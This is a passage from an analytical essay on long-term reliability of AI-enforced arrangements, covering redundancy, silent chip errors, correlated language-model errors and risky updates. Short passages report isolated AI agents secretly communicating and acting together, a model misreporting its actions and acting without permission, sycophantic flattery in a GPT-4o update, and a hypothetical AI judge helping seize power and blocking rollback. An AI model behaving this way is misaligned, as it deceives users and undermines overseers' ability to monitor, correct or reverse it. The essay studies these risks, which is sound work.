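The table applies this formula repeatedly, starting from results that are wrong 20% of the time. In each round, a gate takes the majority of three independent results from the round before.

| Rounds of voting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate if gates fail 1% of the time | 20% | 11% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Error rate if gates fail 20% of the time | 20% | 26% | 30% | 33% | 35% | 37% | 50% |

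Voting with this gate removes errors faster than the gates add them if each gate's failure rate is below one in six. At higher rates, each round of voting leaves more errors than the last, until the output carries no information about the input.

Even below the threshold, the final answer can be no more reliable than the last gate, since nothing checks that gate's output. Von Neumann avoided this limit by representing each bit with a bundle of wires. In the version he calculated in detail, a bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. One layer of gates performs the operation wire by wire. A restoring layer then shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups, which reduces the share that are wrong. If each group takes a majority vote of three wires and 10% of the wires are wrong, about 3% will be wrong afterwards. No single gate decides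 the answer, so the machine can be far more reliable than any of its parts.

The shuffling keeps the errors in each group independent. Without it, a wrong signal could keep returning to the same gates, and the error would persist.

This construction works only if the gates fail less than about 1.07% of the time. With gates that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives the wrong result in about 3% of operations. With 10,000 wires the risk is a few in ten billion, and with 20,000 it is below one in a billion billion. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that failed at this rate would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of his day.

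The exact threshold depends on the type of gate and how the gates are connected. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) proves that the threshold is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%, for two-input gates in formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate.

Below the threshold, reliability requires surprisingly little redundancy. A computation with w operations will probably finish correctly if each operation fails with a probability well below 1/w. Since the failure probability falls exponentially with the amount of redundancy, the redundancy needs to grow only with the logarithm of w. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore estimates that a reliable computation takes about w log w operations instead of w. Going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion only doubles the redundancy per operation. Some functions require this much overhead, according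 to *Quantum fault tolerance with constant-space and logarithmic-time overheads* (2024), and von Neumann's scheme achieves it.

### A memory that repairs itself for ever

Von Neumann's machine needs elaborate wiring between distant parts. A cellular automaton has a simpler design, an array of identical cells that each update their state based on the states of their neighbours. Mathematicians wanted to know whether such an array could store even one bit forever if every cell sometimes updated incorrectly.

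Voting among neighbours fails in a single row of cells. Chance eventually produces a long stretch of wrong cells. A cell at the edge of that stretch has wrong neighbours on one side and correct ones on the other, and voting cannot distinguish them. In two dimensions, Andrei Toom's rule solves this by setting each cell to the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Islands of wrong cells then shrink from one corner until they disappear.

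For a single row, *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (Gács, 2001) gives a much more complicated solution. The cells form groups called colonies, and each colony behaves like one cell of a second, more reliable automaton. The cells of the second automaton form colonies that simulate a third, and so on without end. If the error rate is ε at one level, it is roughly ε² at the next, so one in a thousand becomes one in a million, then one in a trillion. The colonies exist only as patterns in the cells, and errors can destroy them too, so neighbouring colonies must continually clear away and rebuild damaged ones.

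The proof shows that a system can keep information indefinitely even if every part of it is unreliable, including the parts that do the repairs, but only under strict conditions. *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* (Gács, 1989) lists the assumptions behind this line of work. Faults must occur independently at different places and times, with a probability below some small fixed bound. They must also be transient: a fault may change a cell's state but not the rule it follows, so every cell continues to work properly afterward.

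The tolerable error rate can be tiny. Gács and Reif (1988) called the rate covered by their proof for a related three-dimensional design "ridiculously small", though they had not tried to find the best value.

The array must also be infinite. Any finite noisy array eventually forgets its starting state, because all its cells could go wrong together by chance. Gács proves that in his array of N cells, the chance of finding a given symbol wrong at time t is less than

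d·ε + t·ε^h(N), where h(N) = N^(c / log log N)

and c and d are constants. The first part covers recent faults that the array has yet to repair. The second grows with time, like a cumulative hazard at a constant rate. If ε were one in a thousand and h(N) were 10, the bound would guarantee nothing after 10^30 steps. An array large enough to double h(N) would extend this to 10^60 steps.

A finite array can thus last for a very long time but not for ever. To have a chance of lasting for ever, it would have to keep growing, like Sandberg and Armstrong's collection of copies. Physics limits this growth too. Gács points out that nobody could build a three-dimensional array of this kind to arbitrary size, because correcting errors generates heat in every cell and each cell would need its own route for the heat to escape.

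### Silent errors in real processors

Ordinary processors do nothing like this, because engineers have generally assumed that a chip either calculates correctly or visibly breaks down. Google's *Cores that don't count* (2021) challenged that assumption by describing processor cores that occasionally miscalculate. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) described a faulty processor that had caused rows to go missing from a database. Such errors are usually called silent data corruption, because the program finishes normally and nothing reports a fault.

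Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, use figures from Google's data centres to estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. This rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms, and newer generations were not clearly better. Meta (2025) also reports silent corruption in about one device per thousand, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about most.

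The error rates are far below von Neumann's threshold. The typical bad processor in Google's tests gave a wrong output about once in 1,200 hours of checking. At a billion operations a second, that is very roughly one error in 4 million billion operations, while von Neumann's construction tolerates about one in a hundred.

The assumption that faults are transient and independent holds much less well. Defective chips produce errors repeatedly, so running a calculation three times on one of them can give three wrong answers. Running it on three different chips is much safer. If one chip in 1,000 is bad, only about 3 in a million randomly chosen sets of three contain two bad chips, and both would still have to make an error at the same step.

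Errors within a single chip are not independent either. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events affected just one bit, and the positions of the corrupted values followed regular patterns. A code that corrects one flipped bit at a time, like Hamming's, would miss many of these errors. Most of the corruptions looked like ordinary results, and only about 1% produced an infinite or undefined number, which software can easily spot.

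Error-correcting codes work well for computer memory, but *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that silent errors in processors persist despite existing safeguards. Running every calculation several times would catch more of them but use considerably more hardware and energy. Few operators consider that worthwhile for ordinary work, though an institution that valued permanence over efficiency might.

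Operators look for bad chips and replace them. On one of Google's server platforms, tests before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines. Some defects develop later. Meta has found devices that fail its tests only after months of use, which it describes as a sign of wear-out. Mitra and colleagues attribute similar failures to manufacturing defects that worsen in the field, because the failures appear long before a chip should show signs of aging. Both descriptions may be right, as with the slowly growing cracks in the burn-in example.

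Meta runs one set of tests across its entire fleet every 45 to 60 days. At the error rate Google measured, a typical bad chip could produce about one wrong result between tests. Meta therefore also uses a faster system that covers the fleet within days and another that looks for suspicious crashes.

Training an AI model is especially exposed to silent data corruption because thousands of chips continually share their results. Lockwood's *Silent data corruption* cites older reports that Google saw such events every week or two while training a model, and that Meta recorded six in 54 days on 16,000 chips. Some corrupt the gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts the model. Meta warns that training can then appear to progress for weeks or months without improving the model. In one of Meta's countermeasures, which resembles von Neumann's voting, spare machines repeat randomly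 chosen training steps, and training halts if the results differ.

Hardware can therefore come close to what the theory requires if operators run each computation on separate chips, take the majority result, and keep removing faulty chips. But they have to catch training errors before they save the finished model, because error correction preserves whatever weights were saved, including damaged ones.

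### What the guarantee covers

Error correction guarantees that data stay as stored and programs run as written, but it "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data", as Finnveden and colleagues write in *AGI and Lock-in*.

Error correction also doesn't ensure that the stored file matches what its founders intended. Suppose they want to ban autonomous weapons, but the AGI they train and store has learned that armed police robots don't count as autonomous weapons. Because every copy contains the same mistake, a thousand copies running on perfect hardware would all vote to allow the robots. Their agreement would be evidence that the hardware works, but not that the AGI learned the ban correctly.

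Correct execution doesn't prevent the drift that learning can cause, either. If an AI's weights change as it learns, a checksum can show that they have changed, but any useful learning would change them. To find out whether the AI's aims have changed, someone has to compare how the old and new versions would act and judge which differences matter.

In MacAskill's scheme, the stored original AGI makes that judgment. Error correction can ensure that after a million years it is still bit for bit the AGI its founders saved. Whether it judges well depends on how well they trained it and whether it can understand a world that has changed while it was in storage.

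## Failures that strike every copy at once

If the stored AGI has poor judgment, every copy of it does too. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several copies or parts at once. The cause may be an event, such as a flood or a power cut, or a flaw that all the copies contain. The standard calculations for spare units, backup copies and error-correcting codes omit these causes because they assume that copies fail independently.

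### The beta-factor model

Engineers in nuclear and industrial safety often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. They split the failures of each unit into two groups. A fraction β comes from shared causes, which the model assumes disable every unit together, and the rest affect one unit at a time. (This β has nothing to do with the shape parameter of the Weibull distribution.) If each unit fails with probability q in a year, the chance that all n units fail in the same year is about

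βq + ((1 − β)·q)^n

Adding units quickly reduces the risk from independent failures but doesn't change the risk from shared causes. If each copy of an archive has a 1% chance of loss per year, and 5% of that risk comes from shared causes, the shared risk is 5 in 10,000 per year.

| Copies | Yearly chance of losing all, without shared causes | With 5% of losses from shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
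| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 2,000 |

A second copy makes the archive 17 times safer, a third helps slightly, and further copies add almost nothing. An archive with four copies would last 100 million years on average if the copies failed independently, but shared causes of failure reduce that to about 2,000 years.

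Faster repair doesn't help either, because no working copy remains to repair from. The pair of units with one-day repairs had a mean life of 18,000 years when each failed independently at 10% a year. If 5% of those failures disabled both units at once, the mean life would be about 200 years.

The shared part is a residual hazard that the owner can lower only by dealing with the shared causes. With three copies, cutting the shared fraction from 5% to 1% lowers the yearly risk to about 1 in 10,000, which adding copies alone could not do. An even chance of lasting a million years would require shared causes to account for no more than about 1 in 14,000 losses.

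A good record is weak evidence that this risk is low. Over two centuries, an owner who keeps four copies would make about eight replacements, one at a time and without trouble, and would have a 90% chance of never seeing a failure that strikes all four at once.

The model is crude, because many shared causes disable only some of the copies. In *Selecting Efficient and Reliable Preservation Strategies*, Altman and Landau (2020) simulated libraries that keep document collections on several servers. The simulations included major shocks, such as recessions and regional wars, that could remove up to three servers at once. They found that checking and repairing the copies often enough could protect a collection even against these shocks. A shock that removes three servers destroys a collection only if three or fewer copies remain when it hits.

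Sandberg and Armstrong also considered partly linked copies. If half the copies always disappear together and the others are independent, six copies are as safe as four independent ones. The owner then needs more copies, but their number can still grow as slowly as the logarithm of time. Extra copies don't help against a risk that would destroy them all at once, and they expect such risks to dominate in practice. Beyond some point, they write, adding copies brings no further advantage.

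### A measured floor in quantum memory

Researchers can physically measure such a floor in quantum computers, where they can observe a great many failures in an afternoon. Qubits, the basic units of these computers, are much less reliable than ordinary memory, so engineers spread one piece of information over many qubits and repeatedly check them against one another.

In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, Google Quantum AI (2024) tested the limits of redundancy on a 72-qubit processor. The team used a repetition code, which works much like a majority vote among copies, to spread information over as many as 29 qubits, and ran 20 billion rounds of correction in 5.5 hours.

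When 5 to 11 qubits held the information, each additional pair made errors about 8.4 times rarer. Beyond 15 qubits the improvement slowed, and the error rate levelled off at about 1 in 10 billion per round. If the earlier trend had continued, going from 15 qubits to 29 would have made errors another three million times rarer.

Rare bursts of errors caused the levelling-off. Six large ones occurred during the run, about one an hour. Each raised the error rate in roughly 30 neighbouring qubits at once and took a few hundred rounds to fade. The largest code made no errors, which the team attributed to luck in decoding the worst bursts.

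On Google's earlier chips, bursts of errors came about every ten seconds and kept the error rate from falling below about 1 in a million. Adding qubits could not have lowered that limit, and the team credited the ten-thousandfold improvement to a change in the qubits' design.

In 2024 nobody knew what caused the hourly bursts. Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, found a plausible explanation by running a repetition code on one part of a chip while monitoring the neighboring qubits. When ionizing radiation strikes the chip, energy spreads through the material and shifts the frequencies of many qubits for about a millisecond. The redesign had blocked the main way radiation caused errors, which revealed this second way. The researchers then changed the correction circuit to make it less sensitive to these shifts,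 and the bursts of detected errors shortened from about a millisecond to about ten microseconds.

This has not yet removed the floor. In *Correlated Error Bursts and QEC*, a talk on the same work, Roberts, Kurilovich and colleagues (2026) still put it at about 1 in 10 billion, or one error an hour. They suggest adding traps to absorb the energy before it spreads. In simulations, *TETRIS-Q* (2026) found that barriers between groups of qubits make radiation faults weaker and shorter, even when the barriers leak.

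*Resilience of the surface code to error bursts* (2024) finds that a two-dimensional code can in principle survive even a large burst if ordinary errors are rare enough and the bursts are far enough apart. The height of the floor therefore depends on the hardware, the code and the kind of burst.

Google's engineers made progress by finding one cause, removing it and looking for the next. They could do this because the next cause appeared within hours. If an equivalent failure in an AI-enforced arrangement happened once in a thousand years, its engineers would have nothing to study until it happened, and by then it might be too late.

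### Design faults that separate teams share

Keeping copies far apart protects them from floods and radiation, but not from design faults, which every copy shares. One proposed remedy for software is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer compares the results. If the teams' mistakes were independent, two or three versions would rarely fail on the same input.

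In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written independently to do the same job would also fail independently. The programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), a paper on voting among AI systems, concludes from this that engineers must measure diversity rather than assume it.

Programs written without copying can still fail together, because some inputs may be hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version has a separate 50% chance of failing on a hard input, and no version fails on anything else. Each version then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 1 input in 40,000. Instead, they fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 1 input in 400.

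Adding more versions and taking a majority vote may not help. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The next table applies this to yes-or-no questions, 1% of which are hard.

| Chance that a version is wrong on a hard question | One version's error rate | Majority of three | Majority of a very large panel |
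|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40% | 0.35% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 60% | 0.60% | 0.65% | 1% |

Voting removes errors on questions that most versions get right. On questions that most versions get wrong, it makes the wrong answer more certain.

### Correlated errors in AI models

Copies of one language model can give different answers because text generation usually involves some randomness. A majority vote removes much of this variation but not the flaws the copies share. *The Honest Quorum Problem* cites research in which such polling failed to make answers more truthful and could amplify shared misconceptions.

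Using models from different companies may not prevent shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

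Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across different companies and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different method and also found that mistakes overlapped more among more capable models. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. A preliminary check suggested that question difficulty explained little of the trend.

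Neither study shows why the mistakes converge. If the convergence continues, a more capable AGI would make fewer mistakes, but a second AGI would be less likely to catch those that remained.

Later studies measured what this does to voting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge such things as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth is roughly

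n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. On the main dataset ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Human annotators' errors overlapped less by the same measure.

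*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a task closer to the work of an AI-enforced arrangement. When several models answered a legal question wrongly, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the correct answer could not be reliably identified by majority vote.

| Task | Models voting | Best single model | Majority vote |
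|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence judgments, main dataset | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence judgments, second dataset | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the researchers used the answer key to identify the best model. Someone without the key could choose a worse model, and voting offers some protection against that. Still, voting among nine or fifteen models gave little or none of the extra reliability that independent voters would have provided.

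Agreement between pairs of models can also understate the risk that all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models available in June 2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs. Voting cannot select a correct answer that no model gave, so these shared failures limit the accuracy it could achieve. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems, and any mistakes in the answer key would also look like unanimous failures.

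Shared errors threaten an arrangement's survival only if some are fatal. Suppose that once every ten years an arrangement faces a question where a wrong answer would end it, and that all its AI systems give the same wrong answer to 1% of such questions. Its hazard rate from this cause is 0.1% a year, which gives a half-life of about 690 years however many systems vote. The real share could be much lower than benchmark results suggest, because founders would presumably test their systems hardest on the most dangerous questions, though they could not test questions that nobody had thought of.

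Similar errors also weaken the checks that one AI makes on another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. The graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a grader marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

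In MacAskill's scheme, the stored original AGI would probably share many blind spots with the successors it checks. It could still detect drift, but would be much worse at finding a flaw it had passed on to them.

Copies meant to run separately may also interact. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated and acted together.

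### Diversity as a remedy

Founders can reduce shared risk by building enforcement systems to different designs, running older and newer versions side by side, and placing the systems at separate sites. The evidence on different designs is mixed but fairly encouraging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews experiments on software written by AI. In one, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining different models made their failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The improvement depended mostly on which models the researchers combined.

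The choice of models therefore matters, but models from different companies may still fail together, because companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and use the same tests. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the differences between models more directly. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed each pair's texts together, since texts with similar patterns compress better. They then counted how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The most different pairs had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs. This suggests that founders could choose a more diverse set of systems in advance, though even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance.

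In theory, deliberately diverse designs can fail together less often than independent ones, if one is strong where the other is weak. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* attributes this result to Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, who studied programs written by different methods. For example, one system might be a trained AGI and the other a simpler program that checks a few explicit rules. The simpler program would miss subtle violations, but it would be unaffected by a clever argument that misled the AGI.

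Staggered versions help mainly against new flaws. An older version can flag a newer one's mistakes, and it can keep working if a faulty update disables the others. But successive versions usually inherit data and methods from earlier ones, so they may all contain a flaw from the first version.

Separate sites protect against local disasters if they don't depend on the same things. Altman and Landau note that two servers that rely on the same outside storage provider share a risk, even if different institutions run them. Data centres on different continents could likewise depend on one chip factory, one team of administrators or one cryptographic algorithm.

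Digital archives have had trouble achieving even this more modest kind of independence. *Keeping Bits Safe* points out that when an archive's systems are identical, one software bug can damage the same data in all of them. Using different systems avoids this but costs considerably more to buy and run. As a collection grows, fewer storage technologies remain affordable, so more of the copies end up on the same one. Extra spending on safety also raises the risk that the archive will run out of money.

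People are another shared cause of failure. Rosenthal cites a report that operator error caused three-quarters of the data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over 20 years. If the same staff can change every copy, one mistake or one disloyal employee can affect them all. Separate staff for each site would reduce this risk, but would cost more and slow repairs.

A dominant government could pay for a more diverse set of systems than an archive could. But training an advanced AI from scratch is expensive and few organisations can do it, so there may be only a handful of separate designs. The engineers behind those designs would also have learned from many of the same papers and textbooks.

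### Disagreement and complexity

Using different AI systems exposes some mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden, because the systems disagree. Suppose two AI judges each misread the rules in 1% of cases, and both review the same 10,000 yes-or-no rulings a year.

| | Mistakes that both judges make | Cases on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Identical judges | 100 | 0 |
| Fully independent judges | 1 | 198 |

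The independent judges are far safer if the arrangement has a good way to settle about 200 disputes a year. Otherwise the disputes could paralyse it. A third independent judge could settle them by majority vote, leaving about three wrong rulings a year, but only if each case has a right answer that most judges find.

Some constitutional questions have no such answer, because the founders never considered them. Two sound designs may then interpret the constitution differently without either malfunctioning. Over many such cases, the choice of designs for the panel could decide what the constitution means. Anyone who wanted to change its meaning without amending it would have a reason to influence that choice.

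Disagreement is also harder to interpret when the systems have different designs. If one of several identical copies gives a different answer to the same question under the same conditions, an engineer can suspect a hardware fault and replace that copy. If a system of a different design disagrees with the rest, it might be broken, or it might be the only one that avoided a shared mistake. Routinely replacing systems that disagree would gradually remove the diversity that helps expose such mistakes.

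More designs also mean more complexity. Each design needs its own tests, security and specialists, and engineers have to check how the designs work together. One well-understood design could be safer than several whose designers have overlooked some interaction between them.

Even very different systems must share some things to belong to the same arrangement. They all work from the founders' text, so if the text contains a mistake, they may all carry out that mistake exactly as written. They also need a common procedure for settling disputes, whether a vote, a senior AI or a human court, and a flaw in that procedure could make every system fail at once.

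## Repairs and updates that cause failures

Updates can also make many copies fail together, because operators usually send the same update to every copy. Every repair or update carries some risk, and that risk recurs for as long as maintenance continues. Operators can't avoid it by stopping maintenance, because a system that nobody repairs eventually runs out of working parts.

### Perfect, minimal and imperfect repair

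A perfect repair makes a device as good as new, while a minimal repair gets it working again but leaves it as worn as it was just before it failed. Replacing a burst hose on an old engine is close to a minimal repair, because the rest of the engine is just as worn as before. Doyen (2010) treats these as extremes and describes real maintenance as imperfect, meaning somewhere in between.

*Imperfect repair* (Brown and Proschan, 1983) models a device that, each time it fails, has probability p of receiving a perfect repair that resets its wear. Otherwise, it returns to service as worn as before. The paper calls this second outcome imperfect repair, but later work, such as *Nonparametric Methods for Imperfect Repair Models* (Hollander, Presnell and Sethuraman), calls it minimal repair. If h(t) is the device's failure rate t years after its last perfect repair, the next perfect repair arrives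 at rate p·h(t), and wear continues through any minimal repairs until then.

The device's long-run failure rate depends on p. Suppose its hazard rate starts at zero and rises by a = 0.01, or one percentage point, each year. The device then averages √(2a/(πp)) failures a year.

| Share of repairs that are perfect | Failures per year in the long run |
|---|---|
| All | 0.08 |
| Half | 0.11 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.25 |
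| 1 in 100 | 0.80 |
| None | Rises without limit |

Even rare perfect repairs eventually stop the average failure rate from rising, though it settles at a higher level than it would with frequent ones. In an AI-enforced arrangement, restarting a crashed program is a minimal repair if the cause of the crash is still there. Reinstalling a verified copy on new hardware is closer to a perfect repair. Filling a vacancy on a court is also a minimal repair, because the new judge inherits all the old precedents.

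### Early failures after a repair

A part that is as good as new can also fail early, as new parts do. At the failure rates in the Backblaze records, a new disk drive has about a 0.4% chance of failing in its first month, while a drive between four and five years old has about a 0.15% chance in any given month. Replacing the older drive raises the risk of failure for a few weeks before lowering it.

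*Reliability and Preventive Maintenance* (2002), a guide for nuclear power plants from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), warns that regularly replacing parts reintroduces early failures throughout a machine's life. Maintenance staff also make mistakes, especially when they open up complex equipment with many parts to adjust. EPRI puts the chance that such a job introduces a new failure at perhaps 5% to 15%. If the chance is 10%, doing the job every five years adds an average of 0.02 failures a year. In EPRI's model, wear still causes about that many failures when maintenance is well timed.

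According to the Department of the Army's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM) for Command, Control, Communications, Computer, Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (2003), scheduled overhauls and replacements often made equipment less reliable because they gave staff more opportunities to introduce faults. But in EPRI's model, an effective maintenance programme lowers the failure rate by a factor of 14 to 42 compared with running equipment until it breaks.

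### The best interval between repairs

Suppose that wear adds a to the yearly hazard rate for each year since the last repair, and that each repair removes all the wear but has a probability q of destroying the system. If repairs take place every T years, the hazard from wear averages aT/2, and the repairs themselves add q/T a year:

average hazard = aT/2 + q/T

Shortening the interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, so the best interval is √(2q/a) and the lowest average hazard is √(2aq). The table uses a = 0.01 per year squared and q = 0.0005, which means that one repair in 2,000 is fatal.

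| Time between repairs | Hazard from wear, per year | Hazard from repairs, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.01% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 1 month | 0.04% | 0.60% | 0.64% |
| 3.8 months | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.32% |
| 1 year | 0.50% | 0.05% | 0.55% |
| 5 years | 2.5% | 0.01% | 2.5% |

Weekly repairs are about as dangerous as repairs every five years. With the best interval between repairs, the system no longer wears out over the centuries, but it still has a constant hazard of 0.32% a year, which gives it a half-life of about 220 years.

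The hazard falls only with the square root of the repair risk. To cut the hazard tenfold, repairs must be a hundred times safer, and the owner must repair the system every twelve days. For an even chance of lasting a million years, no more than about one repair in 42 billion could be fatal, and the owner would have to repair the system every 36 minutes. Slowing the wear works better. If the system wears a hundred times more slowly, the hazard also falls tenfold, but the owner needs to repair it only every three years or so, and each repair can be as risky as it was originally.

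The formula also implies that nobody should replace a part on a schedule if it doesn't wear out, and most component types in the airline data didn't. Even when parts do wear out, a schedule can be wasteful. EPRI describes 203 failures of one type of circuit breaker, at an average age of 7.3 years. Replacing every breaker at seven years would still have made little sense, because there were thousands of them, most had never failed, and the mean time between failures was far more than a century. EPRI recommends frequent, inexpensive checks that don't disturb the equipment, such as vibration monitoring, so that staff intervene only when they find signs of trouble.

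Redundancy also helps when technicians repair one copy at a time, because a bad repair then usually disables only that copy. An update sent to every copy at once exposes the whole arrangement to the risk q.

### Updates that operators had to reverse

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its software for detecting attacks on Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the resulting crashes to an older mistake. In February, the company had added a detection feature that was supposed to have 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The tests and the first few updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never needed to read it. The July update required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing input, and Windows crashed.

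Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* that the CrowdStrike update disabled 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Ten days later, the number of computers online with the software was back to about 99% of its usual level.

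Faults in AI systems can be much harder to spot than a crash. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints about the programming tool Claude Code to three separate changes in March and April 2026. One change was meant to save time by deleting the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after a break of more than an hour. A bug made the tool keep deleting it at every later step, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and trial use by staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

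The other two changes worked as designed but had worse effects than expected. Anthropic lowered the model's default reasoning effort to make it faster, then restored it after users complained. It also added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one measure. All three changes affected the software and instructions around the model, so a checksum of its weights would not have detected them.

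OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, reinforce their anger and doubts, and urge them towards impulsive actions. Some testers had thought the new version seemed slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but the company released it because users in comparison trials liked it. Willison (2025) records another case, in which a faulty upgrade of the software that runs Claude Opus 4.1 made some of the model's answers worse for more than two days.

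| Change | Effect | Time until reversal or fix |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Computers crashed | 78 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 serving software, August 2025 | Some worse or malformed answers | 56.5 hours |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Excessive flattery and agreement | 3 days |
| Claude Code reasoning bug, March 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
| Claude Code default effort, March 2026 | Less capable answers | 34 days |

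These are only five cases, but the order is plausible. A crash is obvious immediately, whereas a decline in judgment can look like ordinary variation. Anthropic had trouble telling the early complaints apart from normal user feedback.

Companies sometimes catch changes in behaviour before release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, explains that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI evidently checked for these faults, whereas the GPT-4o testers had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy.

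### What staged release and rollback can miss

In a staged release, an operator first sends an update to a small group of machines, watches them for a while, and then sends it to successively larger groups. If something goes wrong, the operator returns the affected machines to the previous version (a rollback). CrowdStrike introduced staged release for this type of update after the crash. EPRI similarly advises power plants to lengthen maintenance intervals in stages, so that a few components reach the longer interval before the rest.

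A staged release would probably have stopped CrowdStrike's July update, because the first few thousand computers to receive it would have crashed. A staged release would have been much less useful in February, when the faulty feature was already on customers' machines but nothing had triggered the fault.

A trial can also miss rare faults. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10 million days of computer use. A week-long trial on 10,000 computers has a 0.7% chance of revealing it, but after release to 10 million computers it would appear about once a day. The most important tests of an AI-enforced arrangement may be rarer still. If a serious constitutional crisis occurs once a decade on average, a year-long trial of a new AI judge has a 10% chance of including one.

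Even a long trial is little use if the operator measures the wrong thing. Users preferred the new GPT-4o in comparison trials, which made its sycophancy look like an improvement. An AI official that always agreed with the government might do well in a similar trial.

Rollback restores the earlier software, but it doesn't undo what the updated software has already done. CrowdStrike quickly withdrew its faulty update, but that didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. An arrangement that uses AI judges could restore the old versions after a wrongful arrest, but probably not after the updated judges had helped a general seize power, because the general could block the rollback.

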